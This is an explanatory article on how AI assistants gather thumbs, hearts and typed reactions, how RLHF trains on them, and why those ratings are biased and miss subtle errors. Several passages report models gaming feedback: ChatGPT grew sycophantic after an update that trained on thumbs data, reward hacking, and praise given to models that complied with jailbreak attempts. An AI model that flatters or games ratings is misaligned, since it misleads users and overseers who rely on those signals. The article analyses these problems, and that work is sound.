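# Asymmetries between positive and negative user feedback in training AI models

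## What feedback do AI assistants collect from users, and how does it train a model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of writing to produce text. The companies record how users react to responses, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button, writing a complaint, asking for another attempt or coming back the next day. Deployment feedback is any reaction or behaviour of live users that a company records and uses to judge or train a model.

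Praise and complaints come from different people at different moments, so they don't form a single scale, and users don't complain about errors they miss. Training on the raw reactions can therefore move a model towards whatever earns praise, even where that serves the user badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes how ChatGPT became markedly more sycophantic after an update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to its training. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Companies still have good reason to collect users' reactions, because users know things about their own needs that nobody else can supply.

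### Explicit and implicit signals

An explicit signal is feedback that a user gives on purpose, and the most familiar kind is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When someone presses either thumb in Claude, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may train on it. OpenAI accepts thumbs even from people who have opted out of training on their chats. ChatGPT has also shown users two responses side by side and asked them to choose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces this interface. In Meta AI, users can press and hold a response to give it a heart, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, also collected written complaints. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot then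 gave a stock apology and sometimes asked what it could have done better (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*).

An implicit signal is feedback that a company infers from users' behaviour. Cursor, an AI code editor, suggests the next change while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts it by pressing Tab. The company trains on which suggestions people accept and reject, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report over 400 million requests a day in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. For its coding agent, Composer, the company has also measured whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the programmer's next message expresses dissatisfaction, according to the tutorial site Daily Dose of DS. Lambert also lists asking for a new response, closing the tab and writing an angry message as implicit signals. Han and colleagues include continuing the chat and returning the next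 day.

Explicit and implicit feedback can be hard to tell apart. Users of the image generator Midjourney pick one of several pictures because they want it, and the company then trains on the pick as if it were a rating. Han and colleagues call the heart an implicit signal, but a user has to tap it deliberately, which makes it explicit by the definition above.

Users give no explicit feedback on most responses. Missing feedback is hard to interpret because the user may have got what they needed, given up, or believed something false.

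### From ratings to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the output is scored, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A program can calculate the score for a chess move or a sum, but not for a letter of condolence, so RLHF uses a second model to predict what people would think of the letter.

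Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They began by paying people to write good answers and training an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the same workforce ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser, and from these pairs the team trained a reward model. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. The gap between two numbers is a prediction about people:

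P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The model predicts an even split between responses with equal scores, and predicts that about 88 people in 100 will prefer a response that scores two points higher than the other. Training minimises −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), a penalty that gets smaller as the model assigns a higher probability to the response people chose.

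In the last step, the assistant responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and training shifts the assistant towards higher scores. No person needs to read these responses, so a limited number of human judgements can guide a very large amount of training. InstructGPT was trained this way. People preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

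Because the reward model only estimates what people want, an assistant can learn to raise its reward without serving them better. This is called reward hacking. Lambert describes a typical pattern in which real quality improves for a while and then falls, while the reward keeps climbing. To limit this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew as the assistant drifted from its starting point.

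RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers increasingly train on the result of that check. According to Lambert, human preferences mainly shape style and other qualities that are hard to specify. If that is right, user reactions matter most for an assistant's manner, which would include any tendency to flatter.

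### Paid annotators and users

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to judge responses for InstructGPT. They had passed a screening test, followed detailed written instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They compared several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers chose what they judged. Any two contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

None of these conditions apply to users of a deployed assistant. They give feedback when they feel like it, by their own standards, and usually on one response without comparing it to another. This unpaired feedback, in which each response is marked good or bad on its own, requires different training methods from ranked pairs. It is also harder to interpret because, as Han and colleagues point out, a reaction at the end of a long conversation may concern the last response, an earlier one, or the user's own part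 in the exchange.

On these grounds annotators look like the better source, but they did not write the prompts, and better instructions cannot change that. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its writer intended, and that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. Han and colleagues argue for user feedback because annotators apply guidelines that researchers wrote, while everyday users may have other priorities. Shuster and colleagues add that paid collection does not scale, and that instructions to annotators determine in advance what the data will cover, even though what users want changes.

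However, users who judge answers to their own questions may prefer the ones that flatter them. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given this risk of sycophancy. An outsider knows less about what the user needed but has less reason to favor an answer that says the user was right.

### The early dialogue systems

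Before the large assistants existed, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a small chatbot that estimated from each incoming message how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the chatbot saved the message as a new example to imitate. If it was below, the chatbot asked what it should have said instead and saved the answer. They tested the chatbot on picking the correct reply out of 20. Adding the new examples raised accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7% when the chatbot started with 20,000 ordinary training examples, and from 44.7% to 46.3% when it started with 131,000. Adding 20,000 corrections helped about as much as adding 60,000 messages from satisfied partners, which Hancock and colleagues attribute to every correction addressing a mistake the chatbot had made. However, the "users" were paid crowdworkers, so the study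 only simulated a deployment.

BlenderBot 3x was trained on the public's conversations with its predecessor, BlenderBot 3, and the feedback they gave. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 94.4% of the new model's responses counted as good, against 85.3% for the old one. In trials with a smaller version, training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no significant gain, probably because the ratings were too few and too noisy. The gains came after a reward model extended the judgements to all the recorded responses.

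The same project allows a rough comparison of users with annotators. A reward model trained on about 94,000 thumbs ratings from users reached 80.7% accuracy, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels reached 88.8%. Training on both, after filtering out unreliable users, gave 89.2%. The test may overstate the annotators' advantage because crowdworkers also decided its correct answers. A user who knew something the crowdworkers missed would have counted as wrong.

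What users wrote was also useful for training a safety filter. Meta's original filter, trained on existing datasets, scored 51 out of 100 at spotting unsafe messages in the BlenderBot 3 conversations. After training on conversations from the deployment, it scored 98. Part of that gap arose because the original filter had been running during the deployment, so the unsafe messages that remained were ones it had missed. Because crowdworkers supplied the labels, the result supports learning from what real users talk about but doesn't show how far to trust their ratings.

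### Several rewards in one sum

A company does not have to choose between the two sources. OpenAI describes training on many reward signals at once, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum:

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ...

Each r is the score from one source, and each w sets how much that score counts. Adding a term reduces the influence of the others even if their weights stay the same. Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan. A frank response scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.3 for expected approval, while an encouraging one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only accuracy counts, with a weight of 1, the frank response wins by 0.2. If approval is added with a weight of 0.2, the frank response still wins, by 0.86 to 0.78, but with a weight of 0.5 it loses, by 0.95 to 1.05. When the approval weight is above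 one third, training favours the encouraging response, even though accuracy still has a weight of 1.

A new reward does this harm only where it ranks responses differently from the existing one. One training run can also change a model only so far, partly because of the penalty on drift, so training more toward one reward leaves less room for the others. Han and colleagues held helpfulness at a weight of 0.7 and safety at 0.3 while they added hearts at 0.1 or 0.3, which cut helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to about 64% or 54%. They trained each objective on a separate set of prompts, so the rewards were not added together for each response, but the helpfulness score still fell as the weight on hearts grew. Hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated, which suggests that agreement on average offers little protection. OpenAI gives a similar account of its 2025 update, in which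 new signals, including thumbs, weakened the primary reward that had limited sycophancy.

### Reward, filter or test

How much a thumbs-up can change a model depends on the stage at which a company uses it. Feedback used as a training reward affects the model directly. Cursor, for example, turns its users' responses into rewards for Composer and can ship a new version every five hours.

Feedback can also be used to filter which conversations enter the training data, as with Hancock's satisfaction threshold. In the BlenderBot 3x trials, Xu and colleagues found that adding all of the bot's recorded responses to the training data raised the share of good outputs from 83.3% to 84.2%, while adding only the responses that passed the filter raised it to 90.3%. However, the same reward model filtered the responses and graded the outputs. On a separate measure, overlap with expert-written replies,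 the filtered and unfiltered versions scored almost the same (16.64 and 16.63). The score rose to 17.48 when training also pushed the model away from the responses rated bad.

Finally, companies use feedback to test models before release. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns live users to different versions of a model and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Han and colleagues were able to forecast part of the outcome using a reward model that predicts hearts. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. They propose blocking releases that score worse, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. These tests don't change the model itself, but a company that keeps releasing the version users like best is still selecting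 for approval, though more slowly than if it trained on the feedback.

### Four asymmetries

Positive and negative feedback can differ in four ways. First, contented users may press the button more readily than annoyed ones, or the reverse, which would make the totals misleading. Second, users can't react to mistakes they don't notice, so a response with a subtle error may get a thumbs-up and will hardly ever get a thumbs-down for it. Third, users may reward a response because it flatters them, even when they recognize the flattery. Fourth, training uses the two signals differently. Meta trained its heart model without any complaints, counting every response without a heart as a negative example, whether the user had hated it or had simply read it and moved on.

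## Which responses get rated, by whom and when?

Users rate perhaps one response in a hundred, and often fewer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzes logs from a coding assistant that Google's own programmers use. Over nine weeks in 2025, 372 programmers sent it about 36,000 messages and gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. At Meta, users gave a heart to about 0.1% of responses.

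*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of those who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. The survey sought out people who had given feedback, so it can't show how common rating is, but it suggests that habitual raters supply a large share of the data. Daily users were more likely than others to press the buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, although both associations were weak. Among the 78 respondents who had never used ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was that they didn't know the option existed.

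Most user ratings of Claude are positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that thumbs-up made up 75.7% of ratings in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. These figures don't show that Claude satisfied its users about three-quarters of the time, because the people who rate are self-selected. The same team found a worrying trend in the rated conversations over the following year, but could not rule out that it arose because different people had started giving feedback.

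### Complaints in the text of chats

Typed reactions lean negative, whereas thumbs lean positive. Nam and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier over every message that followed a reply from the assistant. About 7% of all the programmers' messages were classified as negative and 1% as positive, with most of the rest neutral. The classifier detected a reaction more than 13 times as often as programmers gave a thumb, and it matched human labels in 75% of the cases the team checked. The two signals tended to agree when a message had both a thumb and a clearly positive or negative tone, but there were only 32 such messages, too few to show where the signals differ.

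Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, had already found a similar imbalance in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. They read 300 conversations, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 pieces of feedback in the remaining 223, of which only 9 were positive. Users repeated or rephrased their request in 37 cases, asked for something the answer should have included in 24, and told the model it was wrong, with or without a correction, in 31.

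They then used a language model to search the whole collection and found 173,859 examples, with about 15 negative ones for every positive one. The exact ratio is unreliable, because when they tested the search on the conversations they had read themselves, only 58 of its 134 results were correct, and it missed 43 of the 101 real cases. But it never mislabelled praise as complaint or complaint as praise, so negative examples probably do outnumber positive ones.

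Both teams offer much the same explanation: a user may get a better answer by correcting the assistant but gains nothing by thanking it. This may also help to explain why Claude gets more thumbs-up than thumbs-down ratings. For an annoyed user, typing what went wrong is more useful than pressing thumbs-down, but a satisfied user who wants to react has no such reason to prefer typing.

Complaints and praise also differ in when they appear. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message except the first in each of 109 conversations. Complaints were common in later turns, while praise was rare throughout. By the fifth turn, almost every message contained feedback. That figure is inflated, because many of the conversations came from the set in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, and because a rephrased request counts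 as a complaint. Some of the pattern also follows from how conversations end, since a user who is satisfied early has no reason to write a fifth message. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. In Meta's data, thumbs-up cluster at the end of chats.

Praise can also be a poor guide to what a model should do. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts for praised responses were slightly more toxic than average in both datasets they studied. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise as encouragement. A developer who trained the model on all praised responses would reward some of that compliance.

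### Satisfaction by topic

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of ChatGPT use, applied automated classifiers to a representative sample of conversations and found more satisfaction than dissatisfaction. According to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, "good" interactions outnumbered "bad" ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025. The ratio was above 7 for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for multimedia, which includes making images.

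These figures come from a classifier rather than from users pressing a button. It uses the user's next message to infer whether the previous response was satisfactory, so it misses anyone who gave up and closed the window. The study does offer one comparison with users' own ratings. According to a passage quoted in the blog post *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, messages asking for information or advice score higher both on the classifier and in direct user feedback. That agreement on one broad kind of request doesn't tell us whether thumbs ratings would also show a four-to-one ratio.

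Even people find it hard to judge satisfaction from a transcript. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that when researchers checked their classifiers against human labels on 149 public conversations, the human labellers hardly agreed with each other about the quality of an interaction. Their kappa was 0.13, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The choice of classifier also matters a great deal. Google's programmers and the people asking ChatGPT for technical help were doing broadly similar work, but typed reactions ran about seven to one negative in the Google study and 2.7 to one positive in the ChatGPT study. The studies had different users and different rules for classifying reactions. Google's classifier measured emotional tone, so a programmer who was pleased with an answer and went straight on to the next task counted as neutral.

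The order of the topics is more informative than the ratios. Users can easily see that code doesn't run or that a hand in a picture has six fingers, but they have no comparable test when they ask for help putting a feeling into words. Self-expression may score high because ChatGPT is better at it, or because users find less to object to.

### Is typed feedback too noisy to train on?

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which the user had complained, had GPT-4o mini write new answers, and trained smaller models on those answers. GPT-4o mini saw either the original request alone or the request and the complaint. Some of the data came from WildChat, a collection of chats that people shared in exchange for free use of GPT models. With that data, including the complaint raised one model's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on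 MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. It lowered the model's score from 27.97 to 23.38 on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when the instructions are already clear.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the fault lies largely with the automated judges that score such experiments. They first removed complaints that reflected personal taste, such as a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan, which left about 48% of complaints. Two models then revised the original responses, both with and without seeing the complaint. Seeing it raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. In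 cases where the complaint had made the difference, a strong language model acting as judge preferred the repaired response just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The test on real chats is somewhat circular, because a revision counted as a success if it addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions came from a model that had read the complaint. The automated check for success also agreed only weakly with human labels (kappa 0.24). A companion experiment gives firmer evidence, because the researchers had a model plant known errors in good answers, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account. Feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's from 43% to 78%, and the automated check agreed well with human labels (kappa 0.81). But the model that planted each error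 also wrote the feedback, so these results show how much an accurate complaint helps, and real users are often less precise.

Even so, the result is a good reason to use feedback from users. They point out some problems that a capable model misses when it reviews its own answer, and a similar model used as a judge may not detect when those problems have been fixed.

### Why users say nothing

In many conversations, users type no usable feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that searched 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations and found feedback in 38,992, or just under 4%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback in a far larger share of the conversations they read, partly because they looked only at chats with several turns, where the user had a chance to react.

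Sharma, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 16 users, 11 of them experienced with complex tasks, to find out why people hold back feedback. Most of the reasons involved effort. Many users just sent the request again, "out of sheer laziness" as one put it. Others knew that an answer was wrong but couldn't explain why, particularly with visual problems. Several gave up on the conversation and started a new one, tried a rival product or finished the work by hand. One participant stopped giving feedback after the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice.

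Some participants had no complaint because they hadn't checked the answer. One described reading an answer as "more of a gut check", and another admitted to copying and pasting when short of time. The inexperienced users didn't give feedback because they didn't realise the assistant could take it. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each motive is, but they suggest that some motives become more likely when the answer is bad.

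The interface can change this somewhat. The same team built a chat assistant that let users comment on highlighted passages and asked follow-up questions when a complaint was vague. In a trial with 20 people on writing tasks, users gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT.

### How the buttons shape the answer

Companies decide which kinds of feedback are easy to give. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with generative AI features, 32 of which let users give feedback. Almost all of the 32 asked for negative feedback, but they asked for positive feedback much less often or in less detail. Many submitted a thumbs-up immediately but opened a form after a thumbs-down. Companies with this design learn a lot about why users complain but very little about why they approve.

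Some products asked for both praise and complaints on their website but only for complaints in their mobile app. If users moved from laptops to phones, the ratio of praise to complaints would change even if the model stayed the same.

Placement affects how many people respond. All 13 participants in the team's user tests noticed thumbs placed below the response. Buttons are harder to find when they appear only after the user hovers over a response or presses and holds it. Meta's heart requires a press and hold, which may be one reason for its low rate.

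Participants also disagreed about whether a thumb rated the response on the screen or the whole feature. Some saw the thumbs as a vote on whether the answer was useful, so for serious problems, such as harmful content, they looked for a way to report them instead. If people generally do this, the most serious complaints are the least likely to appear in thumbs data. The lists of reasons that follow a thumbs-down may add to the problem, because they always covered quality issues such as relevance or accuracy but only sometimes offered bias, harm or offensive content. Frik and colleagues warn that labels such as "Like" and "Helpful" may steer users in the same direction.

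Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey is consistent with this pattern. OpenAI had publicly asked for reports of harmful output when it launched ChatGPT, yet social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives among people who wrote comments. The interface at that time also gave users no way to revise a rating, so someone who later discovered that an answer was wrong could not take back a thumbs-up.

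### Lessons from reviews and marketplaces

Economists and marketing researchers encountered the same difficulty long before chatbots. In *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) describe the typical pattern on Amazon, where products collect many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between, so a chart of the counts resembles a letter J. They argue that this happens because people tend to buy things they already expect to like, and buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews. When the researchers had every student in a group rate a music CD, the ratings formed a single peak near the middle.

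Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, found that satisfied eBay traders were more likely to leave a rating than dissatisfied ones. They studied auctions of rare coins, where more than 99% of the ratings left were positive. Buyers and sellers rated each other, and the researchers used the pattern of who left ratings and who didn't to estimate how the unrated trades had gone. They concluded that the true rate of satisfaction was well below 99%. Some dissatisfied traders stayed silent for fear of retaliation, since at that time a seller could answer a bad rating with another.

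In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) divided each seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including unrated ones, so missing ratings lowered the score. Sellers who looked identical on the usual score, where the median was 100%, differed widely on this one. In an experiment on eBay, buyers were more likely to return and buy again when search results ranked sellers with better adjusted scores higher.

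Like this approach, Meta's heart model counts silence against a response, but silence is weaker evidence in Meta's case. Most eBay buyers left a rating, so a missing one was informative. When people react to one response in a thousand, a missing heart mostly reflects how rarely people press the button. Fear of retaliation also has no obvious counterpart in a chat with an assistant, so the direction of eBay's bias may not apply there.

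### Missing not at random

Statisticians have a precise way to describe the problem. Suppose every user had a rating in mind for every response. Let Y be 1 if that rating would be a thumbs-up and 0 if it would be a thumbs-down, and let R be 1 if the user actually records it. Let X stand for what the company can observe about the exchange, such as its topic and length. The propensity is the probability that the response receives a rating, and there are three cases:

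- Ratings are missing completely at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) is the same for every response.
- They are missing at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Programmers may rate less often than poets, but among programmers with similar requests, the happy and the unhappy are equally likely to press a button.
- They are missing not at random if P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) differs from P(R = 1 | X, Y = 0), so that the chance of a rating depends on the rating itself even after the company accounts for everything it can observe.

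A company can repair the middle case by giving more weight to groups that rate less. The last case is much harder. Let a be the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Bayes' rule then gives

observed odds of a thumbs-up = true odds × (a / b)

On Claude, thumbs-up outnumber thumbs-down by roughly three to one. At exactly that ratio, 75% of users are satisfied if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The share falls to 50% if satisfied users are three times as likely to rate, and rises to 90% if dissatisfied users are. All three situations produce the same thumbs data, so the company can't distinguish them by collecting more of it. It needs outside information, such as ratings from randomly chosen users who all agree to give one. Propensity weighting, which weights each rating in inverse proportion to its chance of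 being recorded, also depends on this information.

### A worked example

To see how these effects combine, suppose an assistant gives 100,000 responses, of which 70,000 are correct, 20,000 contain a subtle error and 10,000 are plainly bad.

| Response | Number | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Share rated | Approval among rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70,000 | 1,400 | 70 | 2.1% | 95% |
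| Subtle error | 20,000 | 400 | 40 | 2.2% | 91% |
| Plainly bad | 10,000 | 20 | 500 | 5.2% | 4% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,820 | 610 | 2.4% | 75% |

Obvious failures make up a tenth of the responses but receive 82% of the thumbs-down ratings, so a developer who reads through the responses rated thumbs-down will find real problems quickly.

Ratings barely distinguish subtly wrong responses from correct ones. Users give a thumbs-up to 2% of each, so a thumbs-up doesn't help tell them apart. More than a fifth of all thumbs-up (400 of 1,820) go to answers that contain a mistake. A thumbs-down is twice as likely on a subtly wrong response as on a correct one, but only 40 of the 20,000 subtly wrong responses get one. The absence of a rating doesn't help either, because the unrated responses contain almost the same mixture as the full set.

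Collecting more ratings would not solve this. If the company persuaded everyone to rate, and the silent users in each row held the same opinions as those who had already rated, overall approval would rise from 75% to 85% because the plainly bad responses would no longer be overrepresented. The share of correct responses would stay at 70%. The added ratings would give a more accurate measure of what users think, but they wouldn't reveal errors that users never noticed.

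The weakness matters most when a company compares two versions of a model. If a new version turned 5,000 of the plainly bad responses into subtly wrong ones, and users kept rating each kind of response at the same rates, approval would rise from 75% to 84%, although the assistant would give no more correct answers. If another version turned 5,000 subtly wrong responses into correct ones, approval would rise only from 74.9% to 75.1%.

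## Which errors do users fail to report?

An error leads to a complaint only if several things happen. The user has to be able to recognize it, and often has to check the answer against something else. They have to find out while the chat is still open, or care enough to go back to it, and then they have to bother to report it. Each step loses some errors, and the losses multiply:

P(complaint | error) = P(noticed) × P(in time | noticed) × P(reported | noticed in time)

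Suppose users notice 8% of subtle errors, half of them in time to report them, and report 5% of those. They would then report 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.002 of the errors, or one in 500, the same rate as in the earlier example of 100,000 responses. If they noticed every error immediately, they would report one in 20. These numbers are invented, but researchers have measured some of these rates.

### Recognizing a wrong answer

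Even people who know a subject miss errors in answers about it. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave 12 programmers pairs of answers to programming questions, one from ChatGPT and one from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The programmers failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. They knew their task was to judge correctness, and they could search the web and run code, so people using ChatGPT in a hurry probably miss more.

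Seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's thorough and logical explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between expertise and missed errors, but with only 56 pairs of answers they could easily have overlooked one. The study used the free 2023 version of ChatGPT, which gave wrong information in 52% of its answers to a larger set of questions. Current assistants make far fewer such mistakes but still give fluent explanations.

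Users interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One participant sometimes relied on odd phrasing to spot errors. Neither method helps much when someone asks about an unfamiliar subject and gets a well-written answer.

Confident wording makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write in a cautious or very assertive tone. They then asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark which responses contained factual errors. They also carefully checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

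| Tone of response | Factual errors found by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Very assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The very assertive responses contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported less than a third as many. The cautious responses had fewer true errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have biased their own judgements, but the gap between the two columns is large.

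In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors while another group imagined being the user and gave each response an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive responses also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). A reward model trained on overall approval can learn the same priorities, and Meta's heart-based reward model was weak on facts.

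Missing information is especially hard to notice. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read a model's reasoning containing various flaws. They detected omissions least often, and people who missed a flaw still tended to report high trust. For example, an answer about a medicine may leave out who shouldn't take it without containing a false sentence.

When users do sense a problem, their feedback can be useful even if they don't know the right answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tried short messages in their experiment with planted errors that pointed to the problem without correcting it, such as "I think the location is wrong". Gemini 3 Flash repaired 91% of the errors with these hints, compared with 82% when it revised the answer on its own.

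### Checking the answer

People who can't recognize an error on sight can still find it by looking up the claim, but surveys suggest that many don't. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content. It also cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it.

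Respondents in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) described themselves as somewhat more careful. They reported double-checking to a moderate degree, and 38.9% said that high stakes prompted them to do so. On average, though, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when information seems obviously false. People who check only then will catch some obvious errors but almost no subtle ones.

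Records of what people do may be more reliable than what they say about themselves. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded how they used the sources. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's sources, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5 and stayed high even for systems with less accurate sources. The study was small and preliminary, the students didn't choose the questions, and cursor movements don't show whether someone relied on their own knowledge.

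Low rates of checking would matter less if people checked wrong answers more often than right ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested 199 people on six factual questions with a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Some participants always checked and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself.

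If users behave the same way outside the experiment, complaints about factual errors will come disproportionately from people who already distrust chatbots. Participants who checked answers with another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who checked with ordinary web search did not. The questions were obscure, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, and participants earned only £0.10 for each one. People may check more carefully when an answer matters to them.

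The half of participants who got a warm chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often than the half who got a neutral one. A company that makes its assistant friendlier could therefore see fewer complaints about accuracy even if accuracy doesn't improve.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found no significant difference in how much people checked right and wrong answers when the interface gave no sign of the model's uncertainty. When the interface showed uncertainty about the output as a whole, participants reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Showing uncertainty for each token (a word or part of a word) made no significant difference. An interface can therefore direct attention towards errors, but only if the model's uncertainty reliably indicates where it is wrong.

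Users may also check less when the output looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automated classifiers to detect signs that users were evaluating the answers in 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). But they were more likely to clarify their goal, give examples and ask for revisions, so they weren't less engaged.

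Anthropic offers several explanations. Polished work may discourage questions, or people may request artifacts for tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page. Users may also evaluate the work elsewhere, by running the program or showing a draft to a colleague. They are then checking it properly, but the company may never hear the result.

### Finding out too late

Users discover some errors only when they act on the answer. Someone who gets the wrong deadline for a visa application may give the answer a thumbs-up, close the chat and learn of the mistake weeks later. The company then has positive feedback on a wrong answer and no complaint.

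*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites the KPMG and Melbourne study, in which over half of employees said they had made mistakes at work because they relied too much on AI output. They eventually discovered these mistakes, but probably often after the conversation had ended. There is little direct evidence on how long users take to discover such mistakes or how often they return to an old chat to report them.

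Users who discover an error late have little reason to return and report it, because by then they have often found the right answer elsewhere or already suffered the consequences. Some users continue to approve even after acting on a false belief. Most users who notice an error in time still give no rating, for reasons of effort and habit that Sharma, Zhang and colleagues heard in interviews.

### Errors that surface immediately

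Some errors show up as soon as the user tries the answer. A program that crashes usually does so within seconds and produces an error message that the user can paste into the chat. A broken spreadsheet formula or a dead link is also hard to miss.

In these cases users can be better judges than paid annotators. A programmer who runs the code with their own data and software versions may find a fault that an annotator could not find by reading it. Cursor's record of whether an edit stays in the codebase can also capture problems that appear after the conversation, if the programmer traces them to that edit.

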